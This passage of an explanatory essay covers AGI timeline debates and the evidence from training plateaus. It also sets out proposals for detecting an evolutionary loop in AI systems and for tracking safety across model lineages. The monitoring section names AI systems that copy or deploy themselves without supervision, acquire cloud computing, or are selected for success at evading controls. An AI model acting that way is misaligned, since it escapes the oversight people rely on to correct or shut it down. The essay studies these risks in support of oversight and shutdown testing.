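| Result | Probability that the ingredients are sufficient |
|---|---|
| One plateau | 40% |
| Two independent plateaus | 31% |
| Six independent plateaus | 8% |
| One run without a plateau | 80% |
| One plateau in a run so large that sufficient ingredients would stall only 20% of the time | 18% |

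Six similar runs would probably stall for the same reason, so they would not be independent tests. One much larger run is more informative than several small ones, but it also costs more and is riskier if current training turns out to be enough.

### What would change people's minds

In their 2025 debate, by Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. Demski said that if nothing "crazy" had happened by about then, this would be some evidence against deep learning as a route to dangerous AI. Demski would also expect the yearly chance of AGI to drop sharply after 2030, because spending on computing clusters can't keep growing at its present rate beyond then without something extreme happening. That date has not arrived, but the mathematical results of 2026 have removed one of the weaknesses that Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed on.

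Benson-Tilsen gave the AI companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030. One reason to expect AGI much sooner, Benson-Tilsen has said, would be a model that produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often. Another would be a model that performed like GPT-4 after learning from less than ten times the text that a well-read adult has read. No one has publicly shown either. The 2026 results are mostly proofs and counterexamples, and the small BabyLM models described earlier fell far short of GPT-4.

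Benson-Tilsen is reluctant to state such conditions because someone could meet them in an irrelevant way. For example, a small model trained on a large model's internal activity would need little text but would inherit what the large one had learned from the internet. The worry is fair, but without stated conditions, opponents have no clear way to win the argument. Zahavy's claim is easier to test, since a historical model that came up with the premises of a later theory would refute it. None has done so. The forecaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position in 2026.

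### Monitoring for an evolutionary loop

Boudry and Müller's dispute is about how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution, and people can monitor that without first agreeing on what creativity is. Rana and Singh propose that developers check an AI system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
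- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its code, fine-tuning or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, whether that is a benchmark, sales, users' attention or success at evading controls.
- It has access to an environment, for example through a browser, cloud computing or a robot.

They cite Continual Harness, the system that learned to play Pokémon, as a sign that such checks are becoming urgent. It has persistence and variation, and its reviews of its own play work as a kind of selection. But its environment was a video game, and it creates specialised helpers rather than copying itself as a whole. A regulator would have to decide whether those helpers count as new instances.

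Rana and Singh also want developers of powerful agents to keep records of where each prompt, memory, tool and set of weights came from. Their proposed conditions for release include a ban on agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, a way to revoke every variant, and shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. These requirements are clear enough to enforce, but they would detect the conditions for evolution rather than innovation itself. A system could have all five properties and still plateau, as Tierra did.

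Gong and colleagues suggest measuring safety at four levels: a system's state at one moment, each accepted update, the whole trajectory of updates, and the lineage of systems that inherit from it. The trajectory matters because small losses add up. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and an update passes if it lowers that rate by no more than 1% of its current value. Twenty updates could each pass and together lower the rate to 81%. At the level of the lineage, the same fault in several descendants might come from a shared ancestor or just from similar training. Telling these two causes apart requires records of what each system inherited and separate tests of the descendants.

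### Acting under uncertainty

Müller and colleagues base their case for acting now on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They add that feedback could suddenly accelerate AI's progress, so waiting for obvious signs of danger might leave too little time to respond.

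The plateau calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose there is a 5% chance of catastrophe if the ingredients are sufficient, and a safety measure would halve that risk. At a 50% chance of sufficiency, the measure has a 1.25% chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than 80 times as bad as the measure's downsides. If a plateau lowers the chance of sufficiency to 40%, that threshold rises only to 100 times. A measure that made sense before the test would therefore usually still make sense after it.

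People who expect AGI to take decades can reach the same conclusion. Benson-Tilsen gives a low probability of AGI by 2030, but still thinks that even about a 0.1% chance of killing everyone is far too high and that companies should immediately stop trying to build AGI.

The argument against acting is that worst-case reasoning can justify almost any restriction, and restrictions do harm too, as Boudry argues from the example of nuclear power. A long halt could delay life-saving medical treatments, and if only careful companies obeyed it, careless ones could take the lead. The inputs to the calculation above are also guesses. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.005% instead of 5% would need the catastrophe to be 1,000 times worse to reach the same answer. Müller and colleagues themselves rely partly on experts' shared intuition.

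These objections are much stronger against a halt than against the records and shutdown tests that Rana and Singh propose. Those measures cost much less than a halt and would help trace ordinary faults even if AI never became open-ended. The Rio principle covers only cost-effective measures, so anyone who uses it to argue for a halt has to show that the halt would work and what it would cost.
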